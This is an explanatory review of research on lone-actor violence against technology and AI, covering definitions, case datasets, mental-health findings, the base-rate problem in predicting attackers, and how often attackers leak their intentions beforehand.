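# Lone-Actor Violence Against Technology: What Terrorism Research Shows and What It Suggests for AI

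## What is a lone actor, and what counts as an attack on technology?

In lone-actor violence against technology, a person acting without orders from any group attacks machines, the sites that house them, or the scientists and executives responsible for them. The best-known perpetrator is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", an American whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 over seventeen years. In April 2026, US prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Terrorism researchers have studied lone attackers in some depth since the 2000s, but they have studied hostility to technology much less. Most of the evidence relevant to attacks on AI therefore comes from research on people with other targets.

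### Terrorism, extremism and radicalisation

There is no generally accepted definition of terrorism. Scholars had published more than a hundred by 1990, according to *A dimensional approach to analyzing lone offender terrorism* (Borum, Fein and Vossekuil, 2012). *Why an Agreed Definition of Terrorism Matters* describes how governments have tried and failed since the 1970s to agree on an international one. Schmid, who has worked on the question for decades, argues for a narrow definition in *Defining Terrorism* (2023). Most definitions include violence in the service of a political, religious or similar aim, but they differ on details that are important for attacks on technology.

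One such detail is whether a single person can commit terrorism at all. A definition in US law speaks of violence by "subnational groups or clandestine agents", and in the 1990s the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman required an organisation with a chain of command. On that reading Kaczynski was no terrorist. The FBI's wording for domestic terrorism covers individuals as well as groups, provided they commit violent crimes to further ideological goals. (An ideology is a shared set of ideas about what is wrong with the world, who is responsible and what must be done.)

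Definitions also differ on whether attacks on property count. If someone burned down an empty data centre to protest against AI, the Dutch researchers Edwin Bakker and Beatrice de Graaf would not count that person as a lone attacker, because they include only violence against people. American researchers who apply the FBI's wording normally would. Since a large share of attacks on technology are sabotage, this choice alone can make the phenomenon look large or almost non-existent.

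Extremism, a looser word, ordinarily means commitment to aims far outside what a society accepts. A person can hold such aims without harming anyone, so the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security have a separate term, "domestic violent extremist", for someone based in the United States who pursues ideological goals through unlawful force. Radicalisation, the process that leads toward either position, is a change in beliefs, feelings and actions toward stronger support for one side of a conflict. Opinions and actions need not change together, and far more people adopt radical opinions than act on them.

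### From "lone wolf" to "lone actor"

The phrase "lone wolf" comes from American white supremacists such as Tom Metzger and Alex Curtis, who in the 1990s urged followers to strike alone or in very small groups so that an attack would not incriminate the rest of the movement. The FBI named its 1998 investigation of Curtis "Operation Lone Wolf", and the phrase has stayed in use. Borum and colleagues advise against it because it makes people who are often powerless and ineffectual seem powerful.

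Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017), in *End of the Lone Wolf*, object to the term "lone wolf" on factual grounds. They collected every lone-actor case they could find from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, 125 in total, and found that most of the attackers lacked the cunning and stealth the term suggests. Kaczynski had both, so they treat him as an exception and warn against generalizing from him.

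*The Term 'Lone Wolf' and its Alternatives* (Berntzen and Bjørgo, 2021) sorts complaints about "lone wolf" into three kinds. The term misleadingly implies a person with no social or ideological ties, it flatters killers, and analysts misapply it to people who turn out to have had accomplices. Switching to "lone actor" helps with the first two complaints but not the third, since analysts can misapply the new term just as easily. By 2020, "lone actor" appeared in academic titles and abstracts almost as often as "lone wolf", though the public has hardly adopted it. Berntzen and Bjørgo recommend writing "lone actor terrorist" in full, because "lone actor" is so neutral that outsiders may not know what it refers to.

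Researchers agree on the term "lone actor" but not on whom it covers. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais (2015) reviewed more than fifty publications and found no consistent definition. The Danish security service excludes anyone who has ever had contact with a terrorist group. The COT Institute in the Netherlands accepts past membership if nobody else directed or supported the attack. Some researchers count pairs and trios, but Schuurman and colleagues exclude them, arguing that two people planning together already put pressure on each other as a group does. As a result, Pantucci and colleagues write, many studies are "effectively examining slightly different phenomena".

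Borum and colleagues propose to stop asking whether an attacker was alone and to ask how much, along three dimensions.

*Loneness* is the extent to which the attacker conceived, planned, prepared and carried out the attack without help. Help can be material support, such as money or lodging, or expressive support, in which friends or strangers online agree that violence would be justified.

*Direction* is the extent to which someone else told the attacker whether to attack, whom to target and what means to use. It ranges from no instructions to personal instructions from a member of an extremist group on some or all of these decisions. A video that urges all its viewers to commit violence falls somewhere in between, because it may influence an attacker without anyone having instructed him personally.

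*Motivation* ranges from a wholly political, social or ideological grievance to revenge or some other private motive. A grievance is a sense that somebody is to blame for a wrong done to oneself or one's group. Borum and colleagues consider this the hardest dimension to judge, since motives are usually mixed and an attacker's stated motives may not be the real ones.

Kaczynski is a clear case of a lone actor. He is at the far end of both loneness and direction, because he had no known exchanges with other militants and chose his targets and made and delivered his bombs without help. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, places him toward the ideological end of the third dimension, motive, though any stated motive should be treated with caution.

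Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner as it descended toward Detroit on 25 December 2009, is the doubtful case. Some researchers have classed him as a lone attacker because he was the only attacker on board. But he had trained in an al-Qaeda camp, other people had built his bomb, and after his arrest he reportedly said that al-Qaeda had directed him. His motive was ideological, like Kaczynski's professed one, but Kaczynski had no one directing him. Borum and colleagues conclude that Abdulmutallab was arguably no more alone than a typical suicide bomber.

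A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, even if others influenced him or knew what he intended. Kaczynski fits this definition, but Abdulmutallab does not. Direction seems the right criterion because an attacker under instruction has to communicate with the people instructing him, and investigators can hope to find those communications.

### Anti-technology extremism and its neighbours

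Anti-technology extremism is the view that modern technology as a whole is a mortal threat that must be destroyed, by violence if need be. The definition follows the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, who describes a current of ideas without a unified movement behind it. It runs through parts of anarchism, through "eco-extremism" (which sets wild nature against civilisation) and through eco-fascism (which ties the purity of a race to its land). Lubrano finds four elements that these otherwise hostile camps have in common:

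- Technology is a single system, a "megamachine" of people and devices, and nobody can reform it piece by piece.
- Nature and humanity, however the camp in question imagines them, need defending against it.
- An apocalyptic upheaval is close and will sweep the present order away.
- Individuals and small cells should hasten the collapse by their own attacks, without leaders.

The first element most clearly separates this view from ordinary criticism. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and who want a treaty or a ban on certain systems, object to one technology and seek a legal remedy. Whether or not they are right about AI, their position does not commit them to any of the four beliefs. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, adds that some people do want to dismantle the whole technological system but pursue that aim by legal or non-violent means. They are radicals,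 and he warns against treating them as terrorists. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also rejects the idea that scepticism toward AI is a sign of extremism.

Protest differs from criticism because it sometimes breaks the law. People who block a gate or refuse to leave a lobby commit an offence, usually in the open, without setting out to injure anyone or wreck anything. Protest can still be hard to tell apart from violent attacks. In spring 2025 anarchists circulated a call to burn Teslas, and attacks on dealerships followed in several European cities. Large crowds were demonstrating at the same time against Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, over his role in the US government. Lubrano notes that this overlap made it harder to distinguish the public movement from the clandestine one. Counting every incident at a Tesla showroom as anti-technology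 violence would have included many people whose complaint was about Musk.

An attack on any technical site is likewise weak evidence of the attacker's motive. A dismissed employee may set fire to a server room out of spite. Animal-rights activists who break into a university laboratory object to how the animals are treated and may have no objection to technology. In the CNA database of US offenders, which the next part describes, environmental and animal-rights extremists carried out more than half of the attacks on industrial facilities and universities.

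Some attacks are hard to classify even when the attackers explain their motives. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of a data centre at Meudon in France. Its statement accused the operator, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and in genocide in Gaza. Lubrano counts the attack as anti-technology violence because these anarchists often describe technology as an instrument of the state. Another researcher could classify it as opposition to a war. Lubrano also includes the firebombing at Altman's home, though he notes that such attackers may have no ties to any particular ideology. His list of incidents is thus wider than his definition. It is safer to define an attack on technology as violence against people, sites or equipment because of the technology they make or run, and to treat anti-technology extremism as one of several beliefs that can lead to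 it.

### How researchers build the evidence

Almost nobody in this field can run an experiment, and few have interviewed many attackers. Researchers usually compile a list of names and then read everything public about each person. *Lone Offender Terrorists and Mass Murderers in the United States*, a dataset covering 1990 to 2013, drew its lone actors from academic literature, English-language news, the Global Terrorism Database (a large catalogue of attacks) and lists of terrorism convictions.

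*Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025), published by CNA, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, gives an unusually full account of how its cases were coded. The database has one row for each offender and 217 columns, on subjects from weapons to childhood trauma. Two coders filled in every case from press reports, court records and the offenders' own writings, and the team coded a random 5 per cent a third time. The coders had to enter "no" only when they found evidence for it, such as proof that a soldier never deployed abroad, and "not publicly available" when they found nothing either way.

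Information about offenders was often missing. CNA could establish whether an offender had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour for only 65 people, of whom 37 (57 per cent) did. The true figure for all offenders could be anywhere from about 12 per cent, if none of the people with unknown histories had one, to about 91 per cent, if all of them did. Any percentage from such data is hard to interpret without the number of known cases it is based on.

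The gaps are not random either. Journalists write more about attacks with casualties, so people who kill are better documented than people who damage a building. The data sheet for CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (2025) calls court records "doubly partial" because defence lawyers have reason to stress a client's mental illness and prosecutors have reason to play it down. It also states that nobody can use the data for predictive modelling.

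A larger problem is that McBride and colleagues could find no perpetrator's name for 237 of the 599 attacks in CNA's period, about 40 per cent. The database therefore includes only attackers who were identified, and they may well be clumsier or more talkative than those who got away. Kaczynski would have been missing from such a database until his arrest in 1996. CNA also leaves out plots that police stopped early or that the plotter abandoned, because it includes only people who attacked. The main datasets cover the United States, or at most North America and Western Europe, although Lubrano also lists attacks on technology in Mexico, Chile, Brazil and Indonesia.

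### How many cases there are

The US Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019) summarises an FBI study of 52 lone-offender attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to the trade publication HSToday, 33 of the attacks were fatal, and in total they killed 258 people and injured 982. The FBI included only offenders who were both the main planner and the main attacker, had radicalised mostly in the United States, and had acted for an identifiable social, political or ideological goal. It left out cases with too little information or with proceedings still under way.

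CNA studied a different population: 319 people who carried out attacks as adults between 2001 and 2020, including members of groups as well as people acting alone. The researchers scored each person's closeness to other extremists instead of classifying them as lone or not. They excluded 53 people with Islamist motives, whom CNA did not regard as domestic, while the FBI's 52 offenders include ten Islamists. The 319 carried out 303 attacks and killed 236 people, but 182 of the offenders neither killed nor injured anyone. Kaczynski is not included because his last attack was before 2001.

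So the totals cannot be added together, and comparing them is little help in judging whether lone attacks are increasing. Borum and colleagues cite a figure from the research consortium START that individuals without a group committed 43 of the 131 US attacks (33 per cent) between 1995 and 2007 in which a perpetrator could be identified. From 1970 to 2007, their share of known attacks was about 6.5 per cent.

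Nobody can produce even a rough figure of this kind for attacks on technology. The FBI has no category for hostility to technology. Its categories range from anti-government extremism to opposition to abortion, with two offenders under "environmental" and ten under "other". Lubrano reports that no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists, and that existing databases classify such attacks variously as left-wing, anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing violence. For instance, Europol attributes 36 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist terrorism, but one cannot tell from that figure how many of the attackers were targeting technology. Lubrano wants researchers to recode the old records.

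For now, claims of a rising trend rest on lists of incidents. Lubrano writes of "an ongoing escalation", and his list for late 2025 and early 2026 is long enough to take seriously. But a list also grows when people start looking for incidents, and not all of the partial counts he gives show an increase. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. The eco-extremist network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild emerged the same year and claimed 48 attacks, but its activity appears to have declined. Both counts cover networks, and no comparable count exists for lone actors.

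## Do lone actors share traits that would let anyone predict an attack?

Lone actors share some traits, but none that would let anyone pick out a future attacker. Nearly all are men, and criminal records and mental disorders seem to be more common among them than in the general public. But the great majority of people with these traits never attack anyone, and many lone actors have neither a criminal record nor a known disorder.

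### The search for a profile

Much of the research goes back to *Bombing Alone*, in which Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor attacks in the United States and Europe. All of them had died in the attempt or been convicted of it. Three coders independently reviewed news reports, sworn statements and first-hand accounts. The researchers found no uniform profile.

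According to the forensic psychiatrist Michael Welner's review of *Bombing Alone*, the attackers were overwhelmingly male, but their ages ranged from 15 to 69. Half were single, 24 per cent were married and 22 per cent were separated or divorced. Fifty per cent had jobs, 40 per cent were unemployed and the rest were students. About a quarter had no education beyond high school, while 8 per cent had a doctorate. Forty-one per cent had a previous criminal conviction and 31 per cent had a history of mental health problems, so at least 28 per cent had neither. Fifty-three per cent were socially isolated, and 37 per cent lived alone.

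The sample includes pairs as well as individuals, and Welner objects to including the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh had accomplices. He suspects that people who can work with a partner differ from those who cannot. If so, mixing the two groups would hide any pattern among the true loners.

Gill and colleagues did find differences between ideological groups. "Single-issue" offenders were more likely than the other attackers to have a partner, a criminal conviction and a history of mental illness. This category is the study's closest match to attackers of technology, since it includes environmentalists and animal-rights activists. But it also includes opponents of abortion, and Welner points out that the group is small and its causes have little to do with each other. It is therefore weak evidence about someone who attacks a data centre.

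A later review of 109 sources, *Lone-Actor Terrorism – A Systematic Literature Review* (Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, 2021), also found general agreement that no single socio-demographic profile exists. Lone actors tend to be male and under 50, but so do other criminals. Even the averages shift over time. In one American sample described in the review, the mean age at attack was 38 before 11 September 2001 and 31 afterwards.

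Studies disagree about whether lone actors are more likely to have a criminal past. *Who commits terrorism alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 45 lone actors with 58 terrorists who belonged to groups, all of them right-wing extremists or jihadists from Europe and North America. The lone actors had less criminal history. Several earlier studies had found more criminal behaviour among lone actors than among group members, and at least one had found no difference. Schuurman and Carthy also found that lone actors were more isolated, seemed to have weaker social skills and radicalised later in life. These results may help explain why a violent extremist acts alone, but not why somebody becomes a violent extremist.

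### Mental disorder

Mental disorder is the most disputed trait. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with a matched sample of group terrorists. Nearly 32 per cent of the lone actors had a diagnosed mental illness, against 3.4 per cent of the group members (Medical Xpress, 2014), so the lone actors were about nine times as likely to have a diagnosis. The paper reports that the odds of mental illness, meaning the number of people with one divided by the number without, were 13.49 times higher for lone actors. Neither comparison measures how likely a person with a mental illness is to become a terrorist.

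The difference may come from how groups recruit. The 3.4 per cent rate among group members is far below the general population's, and Corner and Gill suggest that terrorist recruiters turn away candidates who seem erratic or ill. The Provisional IRA, for instance, apparently looked for the most psychologically robust recruits because it feared informers. If groups reject people with disorders, those who still want to commit violence have to act alone. Lone actors would then have a higher rate of disorder than group members even if disorder had no effect on anyone's wish to attack.

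A comparison with the general public avoids this problem. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, reviewed 56 papers covering 73 samples of terrorists, 13,648 people in total, and pooled the rates that measured the same thing. "Any difficulty" in the table covers diagnosed disorders, suspected disorders and looser psychological problems. All the rates are lifetime rates.

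| Sample | What counts | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorists | Diagnosed disorder | 17.4% | 11.1–26.3% |
| All terrorists | Any difficulty | 25.5% | 20.2–31.6% |
| All terrorists | Any difficulty that began before involvement or detection | 27.8% | 20.9–35.9% |
| Lone actors | Any difficulty | 36.1% | 29.1–43.7% |
| Other terrorists, including mixed samples | Any difficulty | 20.5% | 15.0–27.5% |
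| General population | Diagnosed disorder | 29.2% | 25.9–32.6% |

Sarma and colleagues conclude that terrorists in general do not have more mental health difficulties than one would expect in the general population. Lone actors may be an exception, with a rate of 36.1 per cent compared with 29.2 per cent for the public. But the two figures do not measure the same thing, because the one for lone actors includes problems that no clinician diagnosed. As a comparison for psychological distress in this looser sense, Sarma and colleagues use a British study that followed people born in 1958 and found that 50.7 per cent experienced it at some point.

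The data are seriously weak. Of the 51 papers that Sarma and colleagues could assess fully, 50 had a high risk of bias. The pooled rate of disorder was 39.1 per cent in studies that used interviews or confidential files, and 21.2 per cent in studies that relied on the press and other public sources. Reporters may not mention a disorder, and most researchers then count the person as healthy.

One comparison in the review reverses depending on how missing data are treated. A European study found signs of mental illness in 36 of 98 lone actors (37 per cent) and in 47 of 300 ordinary homicide offenders, but it had no information on 202 of the 300. If none of those 202 had a mental illness, the rate among homicide offenders was 16 per cent, less than half the rate among lone actors. Excluding the 202 raises the homicide offenders' rate to 48 per cent, which is higher than the lone actors' rate.

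British officials have better records. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues used police files, intelligence reports and some psychological reports on 49 people who planned or carried out lone-actor terrorism in the UK between 1995 and 2015. About a third (32.7 per cent) had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, and most of them were diagnosed before any terrorist activity. Ten per cent had schizophrenia, which is well above the national rate but amounts to only five people.

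Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, coded specialist risk reports on 143 convicted attackers. Police Professional, a trade publication, reports that 57 per cent of the lone actors in the study had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a personality disorder, compared with 45 per cent of those who worked in pairs and 10 per cent of group members. Neurodivergence includes conditions such as autism, which many people would not call an illness, so the 57 per cent does not contradict the 32.7 per cent. *Youth mental health and religiously framed radicalization in the Middle East*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier literature survey that found rates of psychiatric disorder varying from 3.4 to 48.5 per cent across terrorist samples.

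Lone actors, then, probably have disorders somewhat more often than other people, but that would not make disorder the cause of their attacks. Sarma and colleagues argue that a causal claim also needs a plausible account of how the disorder led to terrorism, and evidence that the disorder came first, since life in hiding or in prison can make people ill. Even a disorder that came first may not be the cause. Discrimination and isolation, for example, could make a person both depressed and extreme. Treating the depression would then not necessarily lower the risk of violence.

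There is also little sign that disorder leads to terrorism in particular. Sarma and colleagues reviewed studies comparing terrorists with murderers, mass shooters and other violent offenders. In four of these comparisons, the terrorists had slightly lower odds of a lifetime history of difficulties, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The exception was the European study with the 202 unknown cases.

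### What happens when researchers ask the public

In *Bombing Alone*, 40 per cent of the lone actors were unemployed and 53 per cent were isolated. Neither figure means much without a base rate, which is how common the trait is in the whole population. Until 2020 nobody had measured base rates for most of the supposed warning signs. For *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) turned the items in a codebook for lone-actor terrorists into survey questions and put them to 2,108 people in the UK, the United States and Western Europe. They compared the answers with data on 125 lone actors who had planned attacks between 1990 and 2015.

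People may not admit to crimes or extremist contacts, so Clemmow and colleagues also tried an indirect method. One group of participants saw five harmless statements and reported only how many applied to them. Another group saw the same five plus a sensitive one. If the second group's average is 0.1 higher, about 10 per cent of its members must have the sensitive trait, though nobody can tell which ones. The method failed, producing an impossible estimate of minus 40 per cent for extremist contacts online, so the researchers relied on the 706 participants who had answered the sensitive questions directly.

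The significant differences ran both ways:

| | More common among lone actors | More common among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Criminal convictions, prison, substance abuse, military service, diagnosed mental disorder, unemployment, thrill-seeking, low self-control | Children, university experience, exceptional educational achievement, bullying in childhood, chronic stress, experience of violence other than bullying or domestic violence |
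| Recent events | Job loss, dropping out of education, a personal crisis, prejudice or injustice, rising anger | A death in the family, money problems, relationship problems, disrespect, a broken promise, physical or verbal assault |

Members of the public reported an average of 5.30 stressors from the ordinary, non-sensitive part of the list, while the lone actors had 3.23 (right-hand column). Many accounts of lone attackers describe a run of such misfortunes before the attack, but the misfortunes are a poor explanation for it, because it is fairly common to lose a parent, fall into debt and quarrel with a partner in the same year.

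Clemmow and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be partly an artefact of how the data were collected. The survey participants described their own past year, while researchers had to reconstruct the lone actors' lives from public sources. A journalist will report that an attacker had lost his job but is unlikely to find out that someone broke a promise to him. The result therefore does not show that lone actors lead easier lives. Clemmow and colleagues also think that acute stress may still trigger an attack when other conditions are in place. But the result does rule out using stress by itself to tell future attackers from everyone else.

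Some of the apparent difference between attackers and the public in the left-hand column is probably a difference between men and women. The lone actors were 97.6 per cent male, but 55 per cent of the survey sample were women, and the tests compared raw percentages. Men are far more likely than women to have been in prison or the armed forces. Survey participants may also have concealed convictions, which would exaggerate the gap further.

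Contact with extremism distinguished the attackers from the public more clearly, but was not rare among the public. Almost 20 per cent of the participants who answered these questions had looked at an extremist group's propaganda, 11 per cent had interacted with extremists online and 7 per cent had met members of an extremist group in person. Reading the manifestos of lone-actor terrorists did not reliably distinguish the attackers.

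Clemmow and colleagues also asked about protective factors, circumstances that may make violence less likely. Among the survey participants, 89 per cent said their family disapproved of violence and 85 per cent said their community did. Nearly 13 per cent endorsed using violence to achieve their own goals. These figures don't show whether disapproving relatives restrain anyone, because nobody has the corresponding figures for lone actors.

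Employment, children and a university education are better candidates, since the study has data on them for both groups and all three were more common among the public. The evidence is still thin. More than half the survey participants had a degree, which may mainly reflect who signs up for paid academic surveys. A settled life might also keep people from violence, or people who become violent might find it hard to settle down. Clemmow and colleagues still want assessors to consider protective factors, which most tools for judging extremist risk do not list explicitly.

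### Why a good test would still fail

Even if someone found a combination of traits that strongly predicted attacks, it would be of little use for searching a whole population, because attackers are so rare. The following numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 10 will carry out a lone-actor attack. A test identifies 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. No test based on the research above is nearly this accurate.

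- The test flags 9 of the 10 future attackers.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,990 people, or about 100,000.
- The share of flagged people who are attackers is 9 ÷ (9 + 100,000), or about 0.009 per cent.

So the police would have a list of some 100,000 names, with about 11,000 innocent people for every attacker. A person on the list would be about 90 times as likely to be an attacker as a person picked at random, but that chance is still very small because it starts at one in a million. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 innocent people, the list would still include 1,000 of them along with the 9 attackers. For even half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one person in a million.

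Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The test is right for 99 per cent of the population, but labelling everyone harmless would be right for 99.9999 per cent and would identify no attackers.

Real traits do much worse. A criminal conviction looks like one of the stronger signs. In *Bombing Alone*, 41 per cent of the lone actors had one, against 2.6 per cent of the people Clemmow and colleagues surveyed. At those rates, a search for convicted people in the invented country would return about 260,000 names, including 4 of the 10 attackers.

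Looking for people with several traits at once flags fewer people, but it also misses more attackers, because few of them have every trait. The traits also overlap, so an analyst who treated isolation, unemployment and mental health problems as three separate warnings would partly be counting the same information three times. *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters*, a 2025 study of a related group of offenders, compared 56 isolated public mass shooters with 67 who were not isolated. The isolated shooters were more likely to be unemployed (75 against 58 per cent), to be single and to have mental health problems.

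The base-rate argument is well established in the debate over electronic surveillance. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined software that scans a trillion emails, calls and purchases for 10 real plots. If it raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, it would generate a billion false alarms for every real plot. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviewed the literature on commercial prediction software and described similar statistical problems, as well as practical ones.

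Machine learning has improved enormously since then, and better software could lower the rate of false alarms, but the published attempts do not show that the rate has fallen far enough. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, trained a classifier on 839 quotations from Wikiquote by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. It detected the intentions and attitudes associated with terrorism 97 per cent of the time, but terrorists make up a far larger share of that collection than of any real population. To judge the system, we would need to know how often it flags ordinary people who are angry, joking or quoting somebody else, and quotations from public figures cannot show that.

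*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026) has the more modest aim of helping to "reduce the search space" for potentially violent people online. The researchers try to detect identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group or cause, in the way people write, including in the manifestos of violent extremists. They argue that the topic of a text is a poor guide, since people can discuss extremism without being extremists. The aim is reasonable, but even if the method ruled out 99 per cent of the invented country's population, 100,000 people would remain.

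### Judging a person who has already caused concern

The arithmetic changes when the same test is applied only to people whose behaviour has already alarmed somebody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the police receive reports about 1,000 people who have made threats, and that 10 of them will attack if nobody intervenes. The test would correctly flag 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly half of the people flagged would be dangerous.

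That is too optimistic, because people who make threats probably resemble attackers in other ways too, so the test would wrongly flag more of them. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent, the list would contain 9 attackers and 198 harmless people. Trained staff could talk to all 207, and a conversation or an offer of help does far less damage to a harmless person than an arrest.

Gill, drawing on five years of research on lone actors, recommends looking at "what they do, rather than who they are". Threats, searches for weapons and leakage (telling others of one's intentions) are signs that someone is moving towards an attack, whereas being 25 and unemployed is not.

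Background traits are weak evidence of violence even among people already involved in terrorism. *Beyond binary*, a 2024 study based on confidential records, compared people referred for violent behaviour with people referred for non-violent behaviour. Age made almost no difference to the odds of violence, and neither sex nor psychotic disorder had a statistically reliable effect. Personality disorders roughly tripled the odds, but the estimate was uncertain, with a range of about 1.4 to 7 times.

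A trait can still be important in an individual case. Clemmow and colleagues distinguish between whether a factor is present and whether it is relevant. Relationship problems are more common among the public than among lone actors, so their presence is almost no help in identifying a lone actor. But if a man blames a particular company for the collapse of his marriage and has started to talk about making its staff pay, the marriage is relevant and an assessor should take it into account.

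Assessors can do harm by overestimating risk as well as by underestimating it. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a systematic review, notes that most of the tools lack validation and that overestimating risk can lead to needless surveillance, stigma and longer sentences. Prediction also becomes harder as the period it covers gets shorter. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article on a similar problem in psychiatry, gives a modelled example of patients who have recently left hospital. Predicting suicide over a year produces about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction, while predicting it over a single day produces 4,600 or more. Lone-actor attacks are much rarer than suicides in that group. An assessor may therefore have good reason to call someone dangerous but almost no basis for predicting that he will attack this week.

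## How alone are lone actors, and who knows beforehand?

Lone actors plan and attack without orders, but few live cut off from other people. Somebody usually knows what they believe and are angry about. Fewer people know that they intend violence, and fewer still know about the preparations. This matters because a warning sign can help prevent an attack only if somebody notices it in time.

### What other people know

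Leakage means telling others about an intended attack, either openly or through hints. Mary Ellen O'Toole introduced the idea in a 2000 study of school violence, where it covered pupils' boasts, ultimatums and subtle threats. Leakage differs from a direct threat, which the attacker sends to the target or the police.

Estimates of how common leakage is depend on what researchers count. CNA applied two definitions to the same database of American offenders, some of whom belonged to groups. Under the narrow definition, 31.6 per cent of the offenders had leaked, meaning that they had made a warning, threat or announcement, or had posted or done something on social media related to the attack. The broad definition also counted extremist symbols and an obsessive interest in firearms, mass violence or other extremists, which raised the share to 59.7 per cent. The narrow figure is the better measure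 of leakage, because a person can be obsessed with guns without telling anyone what he intends.

Two studies of lone actors give more detail about what others knew. *Bombing Alone*, by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, covers 119 people. Most of its figures below come from Welner's review, but the figure for intent comes from *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021). The FBI's study covers 52 attackers, and its findings appear in *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), a notice from WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities.

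| What others knew or could see | Study | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The grievance | Gill and colleagues | just over 80% |
| Commitment to an extremist ideology | Gill and colleagues | 79% |
| Intent to engage in terrorism (known to family and friends) | Gill and colleagues | 64% |
| Research, planning or preparation | Gill and colleagues | 58% |
| Writings or videos meant for others | FBI | 96% |
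| Research, planning or preparation | FBI | 25% |
| Behaviour that worried bystanders | FBI | 100% |

The FBI's three figures describe different kinds of knowledge. The 96 per cent covers offenders who wrote or filmed anything for other people to see. That would include both a post from a month before the attack and a manifesto left for the police to find. So nearly all these men wanted an audience, but the figure does not show whether they had one before the attack.

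Only the 25 per cent figure measures how often others knew of a plan. It is less than half the 58 per cent in *Bombing Alone*, probably in part because Gill and colleagues included pairs and people who never attacked, while the FBI studied only people who carried out an attack. Plotters who tell others about their preparations are more likely to be caught before they attack. In another study that CNA cites, Schuurman and colleagues found that 26 per cent of lone actors had shared specific details of their plans, although 86 per cent had told others about their extremist convictions.

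The finding that bystanders were worried in every case is the most striking of the three, but also the least specific. According to WaterISAC's notice, 83 per cent of the offenders had behaved in a hostile or aggressive way, and a relative can worry about a man's temper without suspecting terrorism. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, asked a narrower question and found a noticeable change in behaviour in only 34 per cent of lone actors. The share was 50 per cent among religiously inspired attackers and 15 per cent among right-wing ones.

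According to CNA, 61.5 per cent of the offenders in its database also had contact with police, mental health workers, teachers or similar professionals before they attacked. That does not mean the professionals knew about a planned attack, because the contact may have been about something unrelated, such as a drunken fight.

### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. It affects all three of the FBI's findings, but to different degrees.

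Reports of worry are the most easily distorted. After an attack, investigators ask relatives and colleagues whether anything had troubled them, and an odd remark from two years earlier takes on a meaning it did not have at the time. The cases that the FBI left out for lack of information are probably the ones in which the fewest acquaintances had anything to report. Writings exist whether or not anyone remembers them, but investigators search an attacker's computer far more thoroughly than anyone searches his neighbours' computers. Reports of who knew about preparations can overstate or understate what people knew. A friend who saw a purchase may realise only afterwards what it was for, while someone who knew the whole plan has good reason to deny it.

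In their survey of the public, Clemmow and colleagues found that 23.3 per cent of people knew of someone's grievance and 22.6 per cent of someone's extremist ideology. A further question found that 7.8 per cent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and almost none of those threats can have led to an attack. So even though most attackers leaked, it does not follow that most people who leak will attack.

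### Whom they tell

Rose and Morrison examined court records on 31 people in the United States who planned, carried out or assisted attacks inspired by the Islamic State (ISIS) but not directed by it. Only 12 acted entirely alone, while the others worked in pairs or threes. Twenty-six of the 31 (84 per cent) had leaked, by a definition that included expressing support for ISIS or for violence.

What they disclosed depended on the listener. They tended to express support in writing, online and to the public, but more often shared their intentions and the details of an attack in conversation, with people they took for fellow sympathisers. Twenty-one of the 26 leaked to such people, while only ten leaked to family or friends. The most useful information therefore often reaches the people least likely to report it.

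In this sample, however, many of the supposed sympathisers were working for the FBI. Of the 26 people who leaked, 22 had been in contact with undercover agents, compared with none of the five who kept silent. Undercover agents ask about plans, so some of the leakage was a response to questions, but 18 of the 22 had also leaked to someone else. Rose and Morrison ask whether telling a fellow sympathiser is leakage or simply part of planning an attack.

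Only two of the 26 who leaked began their attack, compared with three of the five who did not leak. This is consistent with leakage giving the police a chance to step in. But only five people did not leak, which is a very small group, and some who talked at length to undercover agents might never have attacked anyway.

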